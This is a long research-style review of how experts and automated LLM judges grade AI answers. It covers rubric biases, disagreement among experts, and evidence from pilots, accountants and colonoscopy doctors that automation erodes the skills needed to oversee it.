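The specialists' comments are more informative than the scores. For one question, the systems had to give evidence that a hidden phase transition, called a quantum critical point, explains how the materials behave. The specialists expected ten lines of evidence, but the best answers covered only a few. The systems missed relevant papers in their own library because those papers never mention quantum critical points. A specialist knows the experiments are relevant even without the phrase. The systems also cited early claims that later papers in the same library had revised.

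The comparison between systems is less convincing. The specialists had chosen the starting point for the library, so they may have considered an answer complete if it cited the papers they knew. The researchers had also instructed NotebookLM to summarise the main competing viewpoints and to prefer experimental results, and the grading rewarded both. Each specialist graded only some of the questions, and the study does not report how often they agreed, which matters in a field this divided.

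Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the systems were out of date by publication, and that getting such a panel to grade new ones is very hard. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) describes the experts' knowledge as "both essential and rare". An automated judge would solve the time problem, but someone would first have to show that it could spot a relevant paper that never uses the expected words.

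### What does human-level agreement mean?

Developers often defend an automated judge by saying that it agrees with experts almost as often as they agree with one another. In GDPval, if we ignore ties for simplicity, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time and the automated judge agreed with them 66% of the time. How good this makes the judge depends on why the experts disagree.

If all comparisons are equally hard, graders who agree with each other 71% of the time must each give the verdict most of their colleagues would give about 82% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would therefore match a randomly chosen grader about 82% of the time. An automated judge that did so 66% of the time would be far behind.

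Now suppose that graders always agree on 42% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 58%. Two graders would then agree by chance on half of the contested comparisons, which again makes 71% in total. Even a perfect judge could match a random grader only 71% of the time, so a score of 66% is close to the maximum. A judge with that score would still get about one in eight of the clear cases wrong.

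Developers need several experts per case to find out which description is closer to the truth. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, and a disagreement between them could mean that one physician made a mistake or that the profession is divided.

An automated judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a medical evaluation in which a panel of language models scored 0.47 on agreement with clinicians, while the clinicians scored 0.43 with each other. They think this is probably because the models were more consistent, not because they had better judgment. Goldberg's formulas, which were built to imitate clinicians, outperformed them for a similar reason.

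High average agreement can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. A judge could miss all of these cases with very little effect on its average agreement.

### Do the results carry over to other specialist fields?

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that language models agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between general chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result helped make automated judges popular, but GDPval later reported lower agreement, both among people and between people and machines, and results in other specialist fields are mixed.

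*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that LLM judges had moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but that agreement varied widely between tasks, rubrics and models. It recommends using automated judges alongside clinicians, not instead of them. A judge that has proved reliable at checking summaries of patient records still needs a separate test before anyone uses it to check treatment advice.

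*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber under the same conditions as human candidates. The models had done reasonably well in preliminary tests, but none passed. The researchers also compared the real examining committee's marks with those of an automated judge, and concluded that relying on such a judge in law can have unwanted results. The study covers only one exam in one country, but unlike in most such studies, the human marks came from the people who decide who qualifies.

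### Length, style and confidence

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. According to OpenMFM, setting a model to write more added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points before the deduction. If the answers were already past the limit, the deduction would remove about 3.8 of those points, so almost the whole gain came from length. The deduction is a simple correction, but a crude one, because some patients need a long answer.

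Appearance matters in GDPval too. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5 to check its work carefully, mainly for formatting errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The graders may have had good reason to care about formatting, since a client would also object to a PDF full of black squares. But a single preference doesn't show how much appearance influenced it. Some graders may also have recognised a model by its style, which would undermine blind grading. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

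A confident tone is harder to correct for than length. Guo and colleagues noticed that the systems tended to write in an authoritative tone, and warned that subtle errors in such answers can mislead people outside the field. Specialists are more likely to notice these errors, which is a strong reason to collect their feedback. This advantage shrinks when a platform gives a superconductivity question to someone whose physics doctorate is in another area.

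### The case for structured criteria

Developers have good reason to prefer rubrics despite these problems. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, nine reviews for each of 220 tasks would take about 3,600 hours for a single model. Graders presumably work faster on a task they have already seen, but few developers could repeat this for every new version. Once physicians have written a rubric, an automated judge can apply it to as many answers as the developer likes.

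Rubrics may also reduce noise. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' leniency accounted for very little of the variation, perhaps because a yes-or-no question about one criterion leaves less room for personal standards than an overall mark. To confirm this, researchers would need the same physicians to judge the same answers both ways. But the criteria have to be specific. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that raters may interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on their general impression.

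Another advantage of rubrics is that outsiders can inspect them. *Are We Grading Properly?* could criticise HealthBench Professional only because its criteria are public. If a reward model had learned the same faults from thousands of comparisons, nobody could have found them by reading the model.

### When experts disagree for good reasons

Combining experts' verdicts is sensible when their differences are mostly noise, but it works badly when the experts disagree for good reasons. Suppose ten doctors compare two answers about treating a frail 90-year-old with cancer. Six prefer the answer that recommends surgery, because surgery offers the best chance of a longer life. Four prefer the one that recommends comfort care, because they give more weight to the patient's remaining months at home.

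A reward model trained on these choices would score the surgery answer about 0.4 points higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred. It would learn the same gap if all ten doctors thought the two answers were almost equally good. Further training would then make the chatbot more likely to recommend surgery, although both groups might agree that it should first ask what the patient wants.

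*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) pointed out that the training methods of the time treated all feedback as equally reliable, although a person may be an expert on one part of a task and a novice on another. A cardiologist's opinion, for example, should count for more on chest pain than on skin rashes. If developers ignore these differences, two poorly informed raters can outvote one expert.

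Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign in HealthBench's data that judging within one's specialty affected how much physicians disagreed. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, and they say this was too imprecise to rule out an effect. Developers who know their raters' specialties could test this better by checking whether specialists make fewer errors on cases where the right answer is known.

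Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the experts' verdicts instead of reducing them to one label. A developer could then distinguish an answer that every physician rejects from one that a minority defends. The superconductivity panel gave credit to answers that reported the disagreement, though the specialists found that NotebookLM sometimes overdid this. For the 90-year-old, a rubric could reward an answer that explains both options and asks about the patient's wishes. To write that rubric, the developer needs the doctors' reasons as well as their votes, because the votes alone don't show that the six doctors and the four disagreed about what matters to the patient, not about the medicine.

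## How does automation wear away skill, and what happened to pilots?

Experts may lose the skill developers pay for once AI does most of their daily work. People in factories, offices and cockpits faced this problem decades before chatbots existed, and researchers have measured it by testing many pilots in simulators.

### Why automation removes the practice it depends on

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plant operators, explains how the problem arises. Engineers automate a process because human operators seem slow and unreliable. But engineers can only automate what they know how to specify, so they leave the rest to the operators. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

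An operator who only monitors an automated process no longer gets the practice needed to take over from it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The feel for when and how strongly to act fades without use, so after enough time spent watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

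Automation also erodes knowledge, because people recall quickly what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations, without that experience, could not have the same skills (never-skilling).

An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators who controlled the plant by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

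Monitoring an automatic system is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings may not help, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic system may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

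Bainbridge saw a more serious problem: engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow every decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

Bainbridge does not say how long this takes. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. It measured the loss as d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (how much scores vary between people). The value of d was −0.01 immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.4 means the average person does about as well as someone who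 scored better than only 8% of people at the start.

People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more when a task called for accuracy than when it called for speed. Checking a diagnosis or a legal brief is mental work in which accuracy matters, so it is among the skills that fade faster.

The figure for a year is rough. Another meta-analysis, of 35 manuscripts on training relevant to organisations, found an average loss of only 0.38. For gaps of more than a day, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and did not grow steadily with the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews had few studies, most of which covered short gaps. The newer review covers only skills that involve movement, so it provides little evidence about purely mental work.

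All these studies also concern people who stopped practising altogether. A physician who works with AI still sees patients, reads the system's suggestions and sometimes disagrees with them. That may be enough to maintain the skill, or it may feel like practice while the skill declines. To find out, researchers have to study people who work with automation.

### Seven years of correct tax forms

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, found such a case by accident while interviewing staff at a northern European accounting firm about automation in general. The firm's accountants had to work out how much of the cost of clients' buildings, vehicles and machines to write off each year. The amounts allowed for accounting and for tax could differ, and they had to track the difference over many years.

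From 2008, the firm used software that calculated the write-offs and prepared the tax reports. The once-frequent mistakes disappeared, and the tax office rarely had questions. The accountants gradually stopped following what the software did, stopped keeping up with tax law, and stopped checking the reports they were legally responsible for. The software could display the reasoning behind its figures, but they seldom looked at it. One accountant answered the tax office's remaining questions by pasting in text from the software.

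The firm had foreseen some of this and had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching them to the others. But one colleague recalled tuning out during the training sessions because the software already took care of everything.

In 2015 the managers decided to replace the software with a company-wide system that lacked this function. The accountant who knew the rules best left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that did not add up. Nobody had entered the differences between the two kinds of write-off, because the accountants had not known that the software used to do it. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors.

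Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Relying on the software saves time, so people pay less attention to the task. Their skill declines, the task becomes harder to do by hand, and they rely on the software even more. Nobody notices the decline because the output stays correct. As long as the software was right, an accountant would send the tax office the same figures whether or not they had checked its reports.

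The evidence consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, who were partly recalling events from years before. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the software arrived, and two of them had joined the department around then, so some of the skill that seems to have been lost was probably never learned. The problems began when managers removed the software, which had not failed, and a firm that kept it might have gone on for years without problems. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers such software highly beneficial and thinks complacency left the team unprepared.

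### What 747 pilots could still do by hand

Pilots are easier to test, because researchers can safely switch off the automation in a simulator and record what happens. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots through about five hours of tests in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

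They started from a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues found a similar division. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Yet when the pilots flew this way in the simulator, they mostly stayed on course. On the final approach to the runway, they missed 3 of 48 speed targets and no altitude targets. They had more trouble with speed when they broke off the landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 targets in one manual condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table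 are inconsistent about which condition had the 12 misses.

The pilots had much more trouble when they also had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons. All had learned this in early training, but none had practised it recently. They could still operate the equipment, and all but one found the beacon. After that, four missed altitudes that they had just read aloud from the chart, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

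The researchers also made instruments fail, having secretly switched off the system that normally alerts pilots to such failures.

| Simulated failure | Noticed a problem | Compared other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags behind | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
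| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they had trouble working out what it was and acting on it in time. During the airspeed failure, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

It is less clear that the pilots had lost these skills. Casner and colleagues had no earlier test to compare with, and the pilots may never have been good at handling unannounced failures. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. The evidence of deskilling is more convincing for navigation, because all the pilots had once trained in it thoroughly. But the navigation task may have been harder than the steering task, so the error counts for the two are not directly comparable.

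About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight computer on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. That would be encouraging for people who check AI output, but the study cannot confirm it, because an easily distracted pilot would daydream more and make more mistakes whatever automation had done to their skills.

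### Does recent practice matter more than experience?

Two larger studies measured how precisely pilots fly by hand. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots. They had to approach a runway through cloud and a crosswind with one engine dead and no autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust, and then climb away because they could not see the runway.

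Examiners rated 78% of the pilots' handling as good and 22% as tolerable but noticeably weaker. The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month predicted how well the pilot flew, but total flying hours did not. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand kept a steadier speed on the approach (r = −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed).

Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures of performance, so about four would have reached statistical significance by chance. Twelve did, and all of them favoured the pilots with more practice. But pilots have some choice about when to fly by hand, and those who do it well may choose it more often, so practice may not fully explain their better performance.

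A study of 126 Airbus pilots largely avoids this problem, because how often the pilots landed depended mainly on whether they flew short or long routes. The airline also picked the participants at random instead of asking for volunteers. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the four groups.

| Group | Pilots | Average career flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
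|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested short-haul and long-haul pilots in a simulator where the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and low cloud. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school. A short-haul first officer with a few thousand flight hours could therefore expect to fly a more precise approach than a long-haul captain with four times as many.

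The two fleets flew different aircraft, which may explain part of the gap, although Airbus designed them to handle alike. It's also hard to blame automation specifically, since both fleets were highly automated and the long-haul pilots had less practice mainly because a long flight takes many hours and ends in a single landing. The study shows the effects of too little practice, and automation is only one cause of that.

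Loss of precision can take pilots outside the limits for a pilot's licence. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded those limits at least once, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains were on average 20 years older, and their latest simulator training had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had been practising manual flying.

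These results don't really contradict Casner's finding that hand-flying skills held up, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while the other researchers measured small deviations. Pilots can become less precise long before they become unsafe, and they may not notice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their own skills higher than their simulator flying justified.

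### Lost skill or confusion?

Air France flight 447 is one of two accidents that come up in almost every discussion of pilots' skills. In June 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. All 228 people on board died. The French investigators concluded that the crew had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. On that account, the pilots lacked the skill because they had never acquired it. The investigators also thought that the flight director display might have misled the crew into believing that their actions were right.

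In July 2013, Asiana flight 214 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck a seawall, killing three passengers. American investigators found that the pilot had accidentally switched off the automatic speed control and that the crew had not watched the speed. They partly blamed the complexity of the automatic systems, which the manufacturer's manuals and the airline's training had not explained adequately. They also criticised how the crew had managed the descent, so skill was a factor, but confusion about the automation was central.

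More practice in flying by hand would not necessarily prevent such confusion. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an accident in which a China Airlines first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally selected the wrong thrust mode. The crew then switched on the autopilot and did not realise that it was adjusting the tail to push the nose up.

The two problems can occur together. Ebbatson describes how the pilots of an Airbus A321 approaching East Midlands airport in England decided to land by hand but forgot to select the right mode, so the flight director gave them no cue to descend. They noticed in time to recover, but the pilot then flew such an unsteady approach that the tail hit the runway. Investigators named inadequate manual skill as a significant cause.

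The distinction matters for AI because a test of unassisted performance only detects a lack of skill. A lawyer may write an excellent brief alone and still not know when a model is likely to invent a precedent. Testing for that knowledge requires watching the lawyer work with the model.

### Flying became safer anyway

Passengers are much safer than they were before this automation spread. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training all contributed, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from automation. But they do show that the improvements outweighed any loss of manual skill.

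A simple model shows how people can lose skill while the system as a whole becomes safer:

accidents per flight = how often a pilot has to take over × how often the pilot then fails

Suppose pilots have to rescue one flight in 1,000 and fail once in 1,000 attempts, which makes one accident per million flights. Now suppose automation reduces the number of rescues to one flight in 100,000, but pilots lose so much practice that they fail once in 100 attempts. Accidents fall to one per ten million flights, even though pilots have become ten times worse at rescues.

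Loss of skill can also outweigh the improvement in a system. If a new medical model makes half as many serious errors as the old one, but the physicians who check it miss three times as large a share of them, more errors reach patients than before. Whether deskilling does harm on balance therefore depends on how fast the system improves compared with how fast people get worse at checking it. In aviation, the improvement has clearly outweighed the loss of skill so far.

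### What carries over to judging AI output

Someone who checks a model's answers has much the same job as Bainbridge's operators. As the model improves, serious errors become rarer and the checker finds it harder to stay attentive. An automated judge can serve as an alarm, but then a person has to notice when the judge is wrong. If the model's answers draw on knowledge the checker lacks, the checker may only be able to tell whether they look acceptable.

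Overseeing AI is closer to the thinking tasks in Casner's experiment than to steering, because an overseer has to keep track of an argument and work out what has gone wrong. But the evidence on these skills is the weakest, because it comes from only 16 pilots who had not been tested earlier. The larger studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and Hoermann mainly concern precise control of an aircraft, which has no close equivalent in rating a chatbot.

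Overseers have an advantage over pilots because they have more time. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, and a physician comparing two answers can look things up. A platform that pays by the task or sets hidden productivity targets reduces that advantage.

In other respects, overseers are worse off than pilots. An instrument can show within seconds how far an aircraft is from the ideal path, and examiners agree on how far is too far. No instrument can measure the error in a chatbot's advice to a frail patient or its answer about rent caps. Without an agreed standard, it's hard to measure whether an overseer's skill has declined, and hard for the overseer to notice. A pilot's decline also doesn't make the autopilot worse, whereas a developer that trains a model on ratings from experts who have lost some skill may pass their errors on to the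 model.

Airlines also test their pilots regularly, in simulators and against licensing standards. The labour platforms' checks at hiring are weak evidence of what an expert can do after several years of working with AI. Even regular tests can miss a decline if the passing standard is low. The pilots whom Ebbatson's examiners rated as noticeably weaker had all just passed their licence check.

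## Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The most direct evidence on whether doctors do lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

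Colonoscopy suits this question because it has a standard measure of how well doctors do it, the *adenoma detection rate*, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. If a hospital switches the system off for some patients, the detection rate for those patients measures how well the doctors perform without it.

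### A fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after it, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system.

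Before the AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, with the AI off, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be anything from slight to severe.

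The patients in the two periods differed slightly, so Budzyń and colleagues also calculated an adjusted *odds ratio*. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of patients in whom doctors found one divided by the number in whom they did not. The odds were 226/569, or 0.40, before the AI was introduced and 145/503, or 0.29, afterwards, a ratio of 0.73. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, and for differences between doctors, the ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Starting from a rate of 28.4%, an odds ratio of 0.69 gives a rate of about 21.5%, which is roughly a quarter lower, not 31% lower.

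### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

Adjustment can only account for recorded differences between patients. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced AI, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients, so adjusting for it could not help much.

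The doctors may also have worked faster. The count leaves out screening examinations, so it does not show that they were busier overall, but nobody recorded how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, points out in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this time could have a large effect on detection. The two periods also fell in different seasons, autumn and winter.

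The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In those examinations, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. A gain that large in Poland should have more than made up for a six-point loss of skill, so the patients may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI may look good in trials partly because it has made doctors worse at the unassisted examinations it is compared with. The Polish data fit either explanation, and the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.

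The fall was also very uneven across the four centres.

| Centre | Before the AI | After, with the AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58/197) | 21.0% (33/157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43/198) | 20.9% (23/110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79/199) | 27.6% (53/192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46/201) | 19.0% (36/189) | −3.8 |

UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* concludes from this pattern that the best performers are most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, so its next rate is likely to be closer to the average. This could explain why rates fell most at the strongest centres, but not why they fell at all four.

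The overall result depends heavily on about 400 examinations at Centre 3. Without them, the fall is 4.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. This is not a fair estimate of the effect, because leaving out the centre with the largest fall is bound to shrink the result.

Even if the doctors did change, they may not have lost a skill in the usual sense. They were still practising, since they did nearly half of the examinations in the second period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need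 when the AI is absent or wrong.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, as if they were waiting for the system to mark something. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for studies to test whether the effect is real.

The consequences for patients are unclear. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If the doctors missed more growths, the additional ones were probably mainly smaller.

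### No decline in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room on their recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group.

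To see whether the doctors' detection changed over time, they used a *cumulative sum*, a running score that goes up when a doctor does better than a target and down when the doctor does worse. In its simplest form, the score after examination n is

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − p

where p is the target rate and xₙ is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if not. With a target of 25%, each examination with an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one without subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 35 of 100 patients ends at +10, and one who finds them in 15 ends at −10. If the doctor starts to find fewer, the curve bends downwards, which is easier to see than a change in a noisy monthly rate.

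Okumura and colleagues drew separate curves for high detectors, whose detection rate before the AI was at least 25%, and low detectors, whose rate was lower. The distinction matters because doctors who find more have more skill to lose. In examinations without AI, the high detectors' curves became steeper, and the low detectors' curves showed no significant change. The high detectors' result is reassuring because regression to the mean alone would have lowered their rates.

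But a cumulative sum can hide a moderate loss. With a target of 25%, the curve of a doctor whose detection rate falls from 40% to 34% still rises, but less steeply. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could outweigh any harm from the AI. And if their detection had dropped in the first few weeks and then stayed level, a trend measured from the start of AI use might look flat. The Polish study covered only about the first three months, so both results could be correct.

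Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed another worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors had found more cancers without AI than with it. They suggest the system may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones.

The researchers' answer, *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), reports invasive cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and rates of 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to cancer. But it counts 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. Since 79 is 3.4% of 2,356 patients, not 4.6%, the percentages are probably shares of the growths found. AI adds many small growths to that total, which lowers the share of serious ones. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were about equally common in the two groups. The gap in cancers also shrinks but remains,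 with 31 found without AI and 16 with it.

The reply argues that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to miss them with or without AI, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching did not account for. This is plausible, but it also means the two groups were not fully comparable even after matching.

### A trial in Norway

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had 13 Norwegian doctors perform colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more, rather than counting adenomas.

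| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations analysed | 1,443 | 4,712 | 5,013 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days with the AI off, in the first months of AI use | In rooms without AI, over three years | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | Experienced doctors: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

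Neither change in Norway is statistically significant. Most of the less experienced doctors' improvement disappears after adjustment for differences between doctors, because those who found more polyps did more of the later examinations. The experienced doctors' fall of 1.1 points has an interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a fall as large as six points, but a loss of two or three points would fit both the Norwegian and the Polish results.

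The Norwegian trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about a year and a half after the first, on average, so some may have lost a little skill through AI while gaining more through practice. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the effect wears off soon after AI use ends, the Norwegian study would miss it. Such a short-lived effect would suggest a lapse in attention more than a lost skill, but it would still matter to a hospital that uses AI on most days and relies on its doctors when the system fails.

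The doctors may also have relied on AI to different degrees. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Doctors who ignore a system are unlikely to lose skill because of it. This makes the Polish result more puzzling, because we would expect from the Canadian interviews that doctors with decades of experience would ignore the AI.

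*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October that searched more widely across medicine, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. But Sánchez selected the sources alone, did not aim to include every study, did not search Embase or Web of Science, and excluded preprints. The review cites neither the Japanese nor the Norwegian study, although both came out before its last search in August 2026 and are listed in PubMed, which it searched. Its count is therefore a poor guide to how often researchers have looked for skill loss and not found it.

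### Misled while the AI is on

Sánchez describes further evidence of automation bias, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

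| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary practice, because real systems make far fewer errors and radiologists know that a patient depends on the result.

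AI can also mislead doctors when it misses a cancer. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Since the readers could find many of these cancers unaided, this is automation bias, not deskilling.

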